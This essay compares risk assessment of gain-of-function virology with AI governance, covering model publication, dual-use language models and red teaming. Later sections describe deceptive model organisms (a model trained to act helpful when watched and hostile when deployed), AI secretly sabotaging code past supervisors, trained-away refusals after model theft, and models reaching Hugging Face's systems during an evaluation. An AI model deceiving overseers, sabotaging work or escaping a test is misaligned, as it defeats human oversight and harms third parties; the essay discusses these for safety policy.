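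Lipsitch's argument from consent limits how far the knowledge gained from an experiment can justify its risks. The people at risk in a clinical trial are a known group who have agreed to take part, but an escaped virus could kill people who had never heard of the experiment. Lipsitch, Evans and Levinson argued in 2015 that gain-of-function research should still meet the standards for human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code's requirement that its results be "unprocurable by other methods". An experiment whose benefits exceed its risks could therefore still fail if a safer one would do as well. This principle is ordinary in medical ethics, though defenders of the research disliked the implied comparison with Nazi science. The harder question is whether the safer experiment would in fact do as well.

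### What the official assessment achieved

NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to do the assessment during the funding pause. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, described an eight-month study with three parts: a quantitative assessment of accidents, a partly quantitative assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits. The study assessed how much riskier work on modified viruses was than work on the natural ones.

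This comparison avoided some of the quarrel between Lipsitch and Fouchier, because it could be useful even if nobody knew the true accident rate. It also left the main question open, because a small increase in risk might be unacceptable if the starting risk was already high. At a March 2016 symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), Charles Haas said that even poor data on laboratory accidents might have helped to bound the absolute risk, and that nobody had said what level of risk would be acceptable. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, two members of the Gryphon team, called for basic research on laboratory safety.

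Others have taken absolute numbers from the study anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites it for a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in American research of this type causes a global pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby had given a similar upper figure for a single laboratory, so Gryphon's estimate for the whole country was considerably lower than theirs. But Gryphon's range still implies a pandemic every 1,000 to 50,000 years on average, far more often than Fouchier's estimate of one every 33 billion years. Gryphon also found deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents.

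The pause ended in 2017 with a review framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). If NIH or another funder thought a project could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it sent the project to a review committee. The committee could recommend changes, and the funder made the final decision.

By early 2025 The New Atlantis could account for only three projects that had gone to the committee. Two had started before the pause and were allowed to resume. The committee approved the third with modifications, but the funder redirected its money to alternative approaches, which is roughly what Lipsitch and Galvani would have wanted. The committee does not seem to have rejected anything outright. Three cases are too few to show whether it weighed risks well, but they suggest that the criteria for referring projects to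 it were too narrow. The coronavirus studies involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology never reached the committee, and the funding pause had not stopped them either.

The rule on alternatives was weak too. Under earlier government guidelines, the test was whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question, and a ferret experiment easily passes that test if the question is about ferret transmission. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted the test to be whether safer work could bring the same benefit to public health. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, similarly complained that the 2017 framework's principle on alternatives failed to address the fact that different experiments can serve the same values.

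### Trying the method on AI

In *Catching bugs*, a 2023 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya looked for lessons in the American rules on select agents. They did not use Lipsitch's estimate, but they supported their favourable view of Canada's rules by citing the 2022 *Science* article he co-wrote.

They distinguish two kinds of regulation: checklist-based rules, which name the dangerous agents in advance and set standard precautions for them, and risk-based rules, which require an assessment of each project. The American select agent programme mostly uses checklists, and they think it has done some good. By 2016 it had suspended or revoked the registration of about ten of its roughly 300 registered organisations, and by late 2021 it had prevented about ten hazardous experiments. But a list of known pathogens cannot include one that nobody has made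 yet. Canada keeps a list and also requires laboratories to assess the risks of engineered pathogens before getting a licence.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend a similar mixture for AI. A fixed set of tests can catch known problems, but a new model may be dangerous in ways nobody thought to test for, so developers should also have to assess its risks more broadly. They admit that such assessments are very difficult when uncertainty is high. They suggest that it may be necessary to slow or pause development, or invest more in safety, until better assessments exist. Lipsitch and Inglesby had supported the funding pause for nearly the same reason.

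The first term in Lipsitch's formula is hard to estimate for a frontier model. It would be the chance of a serious incident per training run or per year of use. Some incidents can now be counted, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but a rate also requires the number of similar tests that passed without trouble, which outsiders do not know. Even a complete record would soon be out of date. A biosafety level 3 laboratory works in much the same way from year to year, but each new model can do things its predecessors could not, and those new abilities are the main reason for worry.

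The second term would be the chance that an incident grows beyond anyone's control. Epidemiologists can estimate this for flu because they have watched flu spread many times. Nobody has watched an AI system permanently escape human control, so there is no data to fit a model to. There is also no data for the third term, the number of deaths, if the danger is AI acting on its own.

Estimating the risk is easier if the danger is a person using AI to make a pathogen, because the estimated death toll can then be based on pandemics. However, the number of people who would try is unknown. At the 2014 symposium, the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz described the risk of misuse as a combination of the attacker's capability and intent, society's vulnerability and the consequences, reduced by the effect of countermeasures. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something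 that could cause severe harm, provide evidence about capability but not intent. Gryphon had the same problem with pathogens, and its assessment of misuse was only partly quantitative.

AI companies could easily repeat Fouchier's mistake. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors conversations and checks who its customers are, and each measure stops nine out of ten attempts at misuse. The company might conclude that only one attempt in a thousand will succeed. But someone who steals the model can run it without the monitoring or the customer checks, and can probably train away the refusals. Precautions that depend on where a model is kept don't work once it has been stolen, just as they didn't work for the samples that left the CDC.

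The benefits are also harder to compare. A ferret experiment answers a narrow question, so a reviewer can look for a safer way to answer it. A general-purpose model might help with medicine, programming and thousands of other things, and no single substitute offers all of them. A reviewer could still adapt Lipsitch and Inglesby's comparison of two portfolios, using time in place of money, and ask what society would lose by getting the same model a year later with better safeguards.

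The method fits specialised biological models, those trained on genetic or protein data, better. Before training, reviewers could ask which dangerous abilities a model might acquire, and whether leaving out data on viruses that infect humans would preserve most of its medical value. It would make sense to ask this early because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The 2026 American policy mostly does not cover this stage.

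### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

M. Anthony Mills, who wrote the history in The New Atlantis, thinks both sides expected too much of risk-benefit analysis. In his view, they treated it as if it could give policy an objective foundation, and argued about the analysis when they really disagreed about what was worth risking. He argues that experts can inform the choice of how much danger a society should accept for the sake of knowledge or protection, but cannot settle it. He thinks the virologists eventually lost partly because they had kept a political question among specialists.

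Mills is right that no calculation determines how much risk is acceptable, and Haas noticed the same gap in 2016. The problem is worse because most of the people who would bear the risk take no part in the decision and so have not consented to it. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, likewise treats the assessment and distribution of biological risks as ethical questions in which democratic governance has a role.

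Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted something better than "unquantified and unverifiable assurances that particular laboratories are safe", but they never claimed that their numbers would decide the matter. Fouchier's reply shows the value of quantifying risk. It would have been hard to dispute a simple claim that his laboratory was extremely safe, but he wrote down each factor, so others could see which ones he had assumed and what would happen if they failed together.

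Rough numbers can also help people choose between precautions. Rozell doubted that any assessment would produce a consensus, but hoped one would push scientists towards experiments that remove the hazard altogether. After the anthrax accident in 2014, for example, the CDC noted that its staff could have used a harmless strain. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* estimates how far regular testing of laboratory workers would reduce the chance of an escape. The estimate can be useful even if the accident rate it relies on is somewhat wrong.

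The public deliberation Mills wants would also need estimates of risk. Voters might reasonably tolerate a laboratory that could start a pandemic once in 33 billion years but reject one that could do so once in a few thousand years. Political decisions can also be careless about risk. The American suspension of 2025 covered tuberculosis research, which even a crude version of Lipsitch's calculation would have separated from work on pandemic flu.

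## Dangerous experiments and their publication

Officials first had to decide whether the ferret experiments should be published. AI companies face a similar decision whenever they finish a powerful model, and by 2019 people writing about AI were looking to biology for guidance. Some have since applied the comparison to AI safety research, because some of it involves making models that behave badly.

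### The advisory board's reversal

The NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board, reviewed the two ferret papers in late 2011. Critics feared that the papers would give a bioweapon maker a blueprint, and one foreign government considered the contents of one paper too risky to post or email. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board who later backed the Cambridge statement, told The New Atlantis that the board was at first unanimous in its decision to tell the world that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals but leave out the exact mutations.

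The board then changed its mind and recommended publishing both papers with some revisions, citing the value of the research to science and public health. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH had funded the experiments, supported the new recommendation. Relman dissented because he thought the risks of publication were too high.

Publishing the mutations and leaving them out were both poor options. Leaving them out would have kept them from health officials who wanted to look for them in wild strains, unless somebody decided who could see the full version. But publication could not be undone. Neither choice affected the chance of an accident, because the viruses already existed.

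Relman concluded that it was not enough to ask whether to publish such work, or even whether to fund it. He wanted more attention to decisions "at the earliest stages of the research process", including whether to do the experiment at all. Lipsitch similarly demanded an assessment before the work went ahead, although he worried more about accidents than about the misuse of published methods.

Early review can't catch everything. In the early 2000s, two Australian researchers altered the mousepox virus to make a contraceptive for controlling mice, and accidentally created a more lethal strain. A reviewer who read only their proposal might well have approved it, so someone also needs to review an experiment again when it produces an unexpected result.

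Publication also affects which experiments scientists choose. Some virologists told The New Atlantis privately that prestigious journals may favour work with real viruses over computer simulations. If so, journals encourage risky experiments before they receive a manuscript, and a review of the finished paper comes too late to prevent them.

### How AI researchers took up the question

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text. The company published its research but held back the weights of the larger versions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It released bigger versions in stages and the full model that November.

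OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in software usually tells its maker first and the public later. OpenAI's critics also borrowed from that field. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that such models weren't dangerous, and later said that their dangers were a reason to release them, so that others could build defences. Two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

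Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that both sides relied on rules made for software, which might not suit AI. They asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders.

The attackers who gain most from a publication are those who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A well-funded state may already know it, and an amateur may be unable to use it. In AI, a paper mainly helps experts, while releasing a model's code and weights also helps people who lack the skill or money to build it.

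Defenders gain from a publication if it tells them something new, an effective defence exists, and they can spread that defence cheaply. Software usually meets these conditions, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Pathogens may not, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

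Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI was often harder to defend against than a software flaw because its misuse exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that. Automatic detection may not solve the problem either. Grover's developers, who built the model to generate fake news for research, found that articles that got past a detector were harder to catch afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, so openness might still be worthwhile for other reasons.

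They also rejected the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Each of the two ferret groups could have used that excuse by pointing to the other.

The ferret papers are a hard case by these standards. Health officials used the mutations to assess wild strains, which is a defensive use, but the mutations could also have helped a skilled group that would never have found them alone. The authors don't apply their test to the ferret papers or draw on Lipsitch.

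Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, came closer to Relman's view. They suggested that assessing risks at the start of a project might reduce the pressure to restrict publication at the end, and pointed to the boards that review research on human subjects. They also acknowledged that early review is difficult because much AI research develops general abilities, whose uses are hard to predict. Specialised biological models are easier to review early, and some biosecurity researchers want to sort pathogen data into tiers of risk and restrict the most worrying data before anyone trains a model on it.

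### Language models as dual-use research

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) proposed extending the biological category of dual-use research of concern to research on powerful language models. They cite Lipsitch among the scholars who questioned the public health case for the H5N1 experiments, but they took their framework from the NSABB, which in 2007 listed seven kinds of worrying experiment, much like the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy.

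They translate each category into an AI equivalent. Research that disrupts immunity becomes AI text that outpaces fact-checking and other countermeasures. Research that changes which hosts a pathogen infects becomes cheap models that widen the range of people able to misuse them. Some of these translations are strained. A more practical problem is that the biological list picks out a few experiments from a large field, while a capable language model would fall under almost every category. The categories therefore wouldn't help a reviewer decide which models to stop.

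Their specific recommendations are more useful. They want standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers who look for unintended harm, and publication of the results alongside the model. They also recognise that rules tied to government funding would not bind the major AI developers. They see much of the label's value as symbolic and political, since it would show that governments take the technology seriously.

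A newer problem is that AI systems can do research themselves. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, discusses systems that propose hypotheses, plan experiments and carry them out with little supervision. It cites the H5N1 controversy, without discussing Lipsitch, as a precedent for restricting the spread of dangerous results. The precedent is weak because the board reversed itself and both H5N1 papers were published.

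The paper's argument about automation is stronger. Making a pathogen has traditionally required years of training and practical skills that no paper fully conveys, so publishing a result did not give everyone the ability to use it. An AI system connected to an automated laboratory might supply much of that skill. It could also produce dangerous findings faster than people can review them, and nobody can take back a finding once it has spread. The paper calls the resulting problem "fundamentally asymmetric".

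Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving vetted institutions access to sensitive systems through monitored online services, with identity checks and records of use. They would also have a separate AI system screen each order to an automated laboratory before the laboratory fills it, and refer worrying orders to people. This is early review in Relman's sense, done fast enough to keep up with machines. Tomašev and colleagues admit that someone might disguise a dangerous order or use equipment outside the monitored laboratories. They also acknowledge the objection that restricted access concentrates power and may slow the search for countermeasures.

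The leading American companies already work partly this way, and withhold far more than OpenAI did in 2019. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let people use their most capable models over the internet but keep the weights, the training data and most of their training methods private. Their reports on dangerous-capability evaluations generally give results but omit details that would help someone cause harm.

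Laboratories keep this information secret partly for safety and partly because it is valuable to competitors. Whittlestone and Ovadya had warned that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They wanted established procedures for deciding what to withhold, so that outsiders could trust the decisions. The NSABB was at least outside the laboratories whose work it judged.

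Comparing the release of model weights to the publication of the ferret papers understates the risk. A reader of those papers still needed a laboratory and considerable skill to make the virus. Publishing weights is more like mailing samples of the virus, because the recipient gets a working model. Other developers do publish the weights of capable models, so when the leading developers withhold theirs, they mainly delay the spread of similar capabilities. Withholding weights also doesn't address what a model might do inside the company that made it.

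### Gain-of-function research on AI

Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train an AI model to show a dangerous flaw, such as deceiving its developers, so that they can study the flaw. They call such a model a model organism of misalignment. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by a team at Anthropic, argues for this work.

The team wrote that almost no strong experimental evidence existed about the failures that worried people most, in which a model behaves well while its developers are watching and pursues some other aim later. Skilful deception by a model would be hard to detect, so anyone testing a detection method needs a model they already know to be deceptive.

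One experiment they proposed works as follows:

1. The researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, then train it with rewards for answers that look helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Each conversation carries a label that tells the model whether it is in training or in real use.
3. The model can reason in a private space, which the researchers can read but the system that scores its answers cannot.
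4. After training, the researchers change the label to see whether the model goes back to the hostile instruction.

If training removed the planted behaviour from every such model, that would be evidence that this kind of deception is unlikely to arise in practice. The team did not expect that result and already had preliminary evidence against it.

A flaw that researchers plant in a model may work differently from one that develops by accident, just as a virus may behave differently in ferrets than in humans. The team accepted this and proposed producing each flaw in several ways, then gradually reducing the artificial help until the flaw appeared in ordinary training, or even when developers were trying to prevent it. The early experiments show that a flaw is possible, but only the later ones would show how likely it is.

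The team hoped that clear demonstrations would also persuade companies and governments to coordinate, as evidence of damage to the ozone layer had. John Wentworth's doubt about whether demonstrations move governments applies more to this benefit than to the scientific one, because a test of a detection method is useful even if no government pays attention.

In the post, the team also admitted that they would be building models "more dangerous than what would otherwise exist". They answered this objection by arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak to cause serious harm, that the work would only adjust existing models, and that nobody needed to release the results. They recommended starting early, while models were still weak. That was reasonable in 2023, but today's frontier models are far more capable, so the argument now supports experiments on small or old models much better than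 experiments on the newest ones.

### The LessWrong dispute

Paul Christiano had led work at OpenAI on training language models from people's ratings of their answers (RLHF). He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), on the forum LessWrong, and listed deliberately created examples of AI failures among the research he wanted to see next. A commenter objected that these were "the same arguments used to justify working on gain-of-function research", but said the comparison was not a knock-down criticism. The comment referred to gain-of-function research in general, not to Lipsitch.

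The commenter mainly doubted that creating such failures on purpose would teach researchers much. If weak and powerful models misbehave for the same reasons, developers will see the problem in weak models anyway and have time to fix it. If the reasons differ, an artificial example could lead people to work on the wrong problem.

Christiano replied that researchers can produce a failure in a weak model well before it would appear by itself, for example by giving the model an even weaker supervisor to outwit. He thought this would be persuasive evidence that stronger models might outwit stronger supervisors, and let people practise detecting and correcting the problem. He also argued that many such experiments carry no risk of a "lab leak". A small model that learns to beat a toy supervisor cannot do harm elsewhere. This differs from the ferret work, where the experiment succeeded only if the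 virus became more contagious.

But Christiano did not claim that all such research was safe. He was also interested in training models on tasks close to dangerous ones, to find out how near they were to a dangerous ability. He accepted that this work, like research on viruses, had to be judged by weighing its risks against its benefits. He expected people to underestimate the risks of their own research, partly because they are attached to it and partly because the least worried people choose to do it. He therefore thought outside oversight was reasonable, which is close to what Lipsitch wanted for virology.

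In a separate discussion, another commenter gave a different reason not to treat the two fields alike. Creating a new pathogen is a bad idea, the commenter argued, because it will probably never appear unless someone makes it, whereas misaligned AI may arise anyway as companies build more powerful systems. If large companies were making deadly pathogens and putting them in the water supply, the commenter added, it would make sense to study such pathogens in a hurry.

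This argument is sound within limits, but defenders of the ferret experiments also said that nature might produce the danger anyway. Its strength depends on how likely the danger is without the experiment, and commercial development makes the danger much more likely for AI than it was for any particular ferret-adapted virus. The argument also applies only to flaws that might arise by default. The same commenter thought the risk of deliberately giving a model a trait such as sadism, which ordinary development would be unlikely to produce, far outweighed the benefit.

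Someone else in that discussion suggested a safer way to test whether supervisors would notice an AI secretly sabotaging code. Researchers could train the AI to insert a bug with a harmless effect, such as deleting one particular file. Lipsitch and Galvani had asked virologists to look for similar substitutes. These may be easier to find in AI, because a test of supervision often needs a model that hides something, but the hidden behavior doesn't have to be dangerous.

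Researchers also have to decide what to publish about these experiments. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, an online forum question, points out that later models may train on code posted online. A published recipe for a misbehaving model could therefore end up in an ordinary model's training data. The post proposes using "gain-of-function" for abilities that "no sane person wants" a model to have, such as knowing whether it is in real use. That definition would leave out most of the worrying cases, since ordinary commercial training gives models abilities that are useful and dangerous.

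### Testing for dangerous abilities

Unlike model organisms, dangerous-capability evaluations usually test for an ability the model already has. Testers may still have to get around the model's refusals or train it further to see what it can do. A common method is red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses and unknown abilities.

Aaron Roberts, who came to AI from bioethics and global health policy, compared red teaming with gain-of-function virology in *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, a 2024 project for a course on AI governance. The two practices seemed alike to him, but virologists faced controversy and heavy regulation while red teaming had met with "nothing but positive regard and encouragement". He asked whether the rules for virology could help make red teaming safer. His comparison was with the research, not with Lipsitch's campaign.

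The contrast was smaller than Roberts suggested, because American rules for virology in 2024 still had large gaps, including for privately funded work. There is also good reason to treat virology experiments and AI tests differently, because cancelling a ferret experiment prevents a dangerous virus from existing, while an AI company that cancels a test still has the model and knows less about it than it would have. An AI test can still be dangerous if it encourages a capable model to do something harmful and the barriers around the model fail.

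OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, so nobody can assume that such tests are contained. The incident weakens the assurance that a model is safe to study as long as nobody releases it. It doesn't refute Christiano's point, which was about small models and toy supervisors rather than frontier systems.

Hugging Face bore a risk from an experiment it was not running. Lipsitch had objected that gain-of-function experiments put people outside the laboratory in the same position. Before a test begins, a reviewer should therefore ask what the model could reach if the barriers failed, and whether a weaker model or a harmless substitute task would answer the same question. For frontier models, that review would have to start before training, because the company already has the model by the time anyone can test it.
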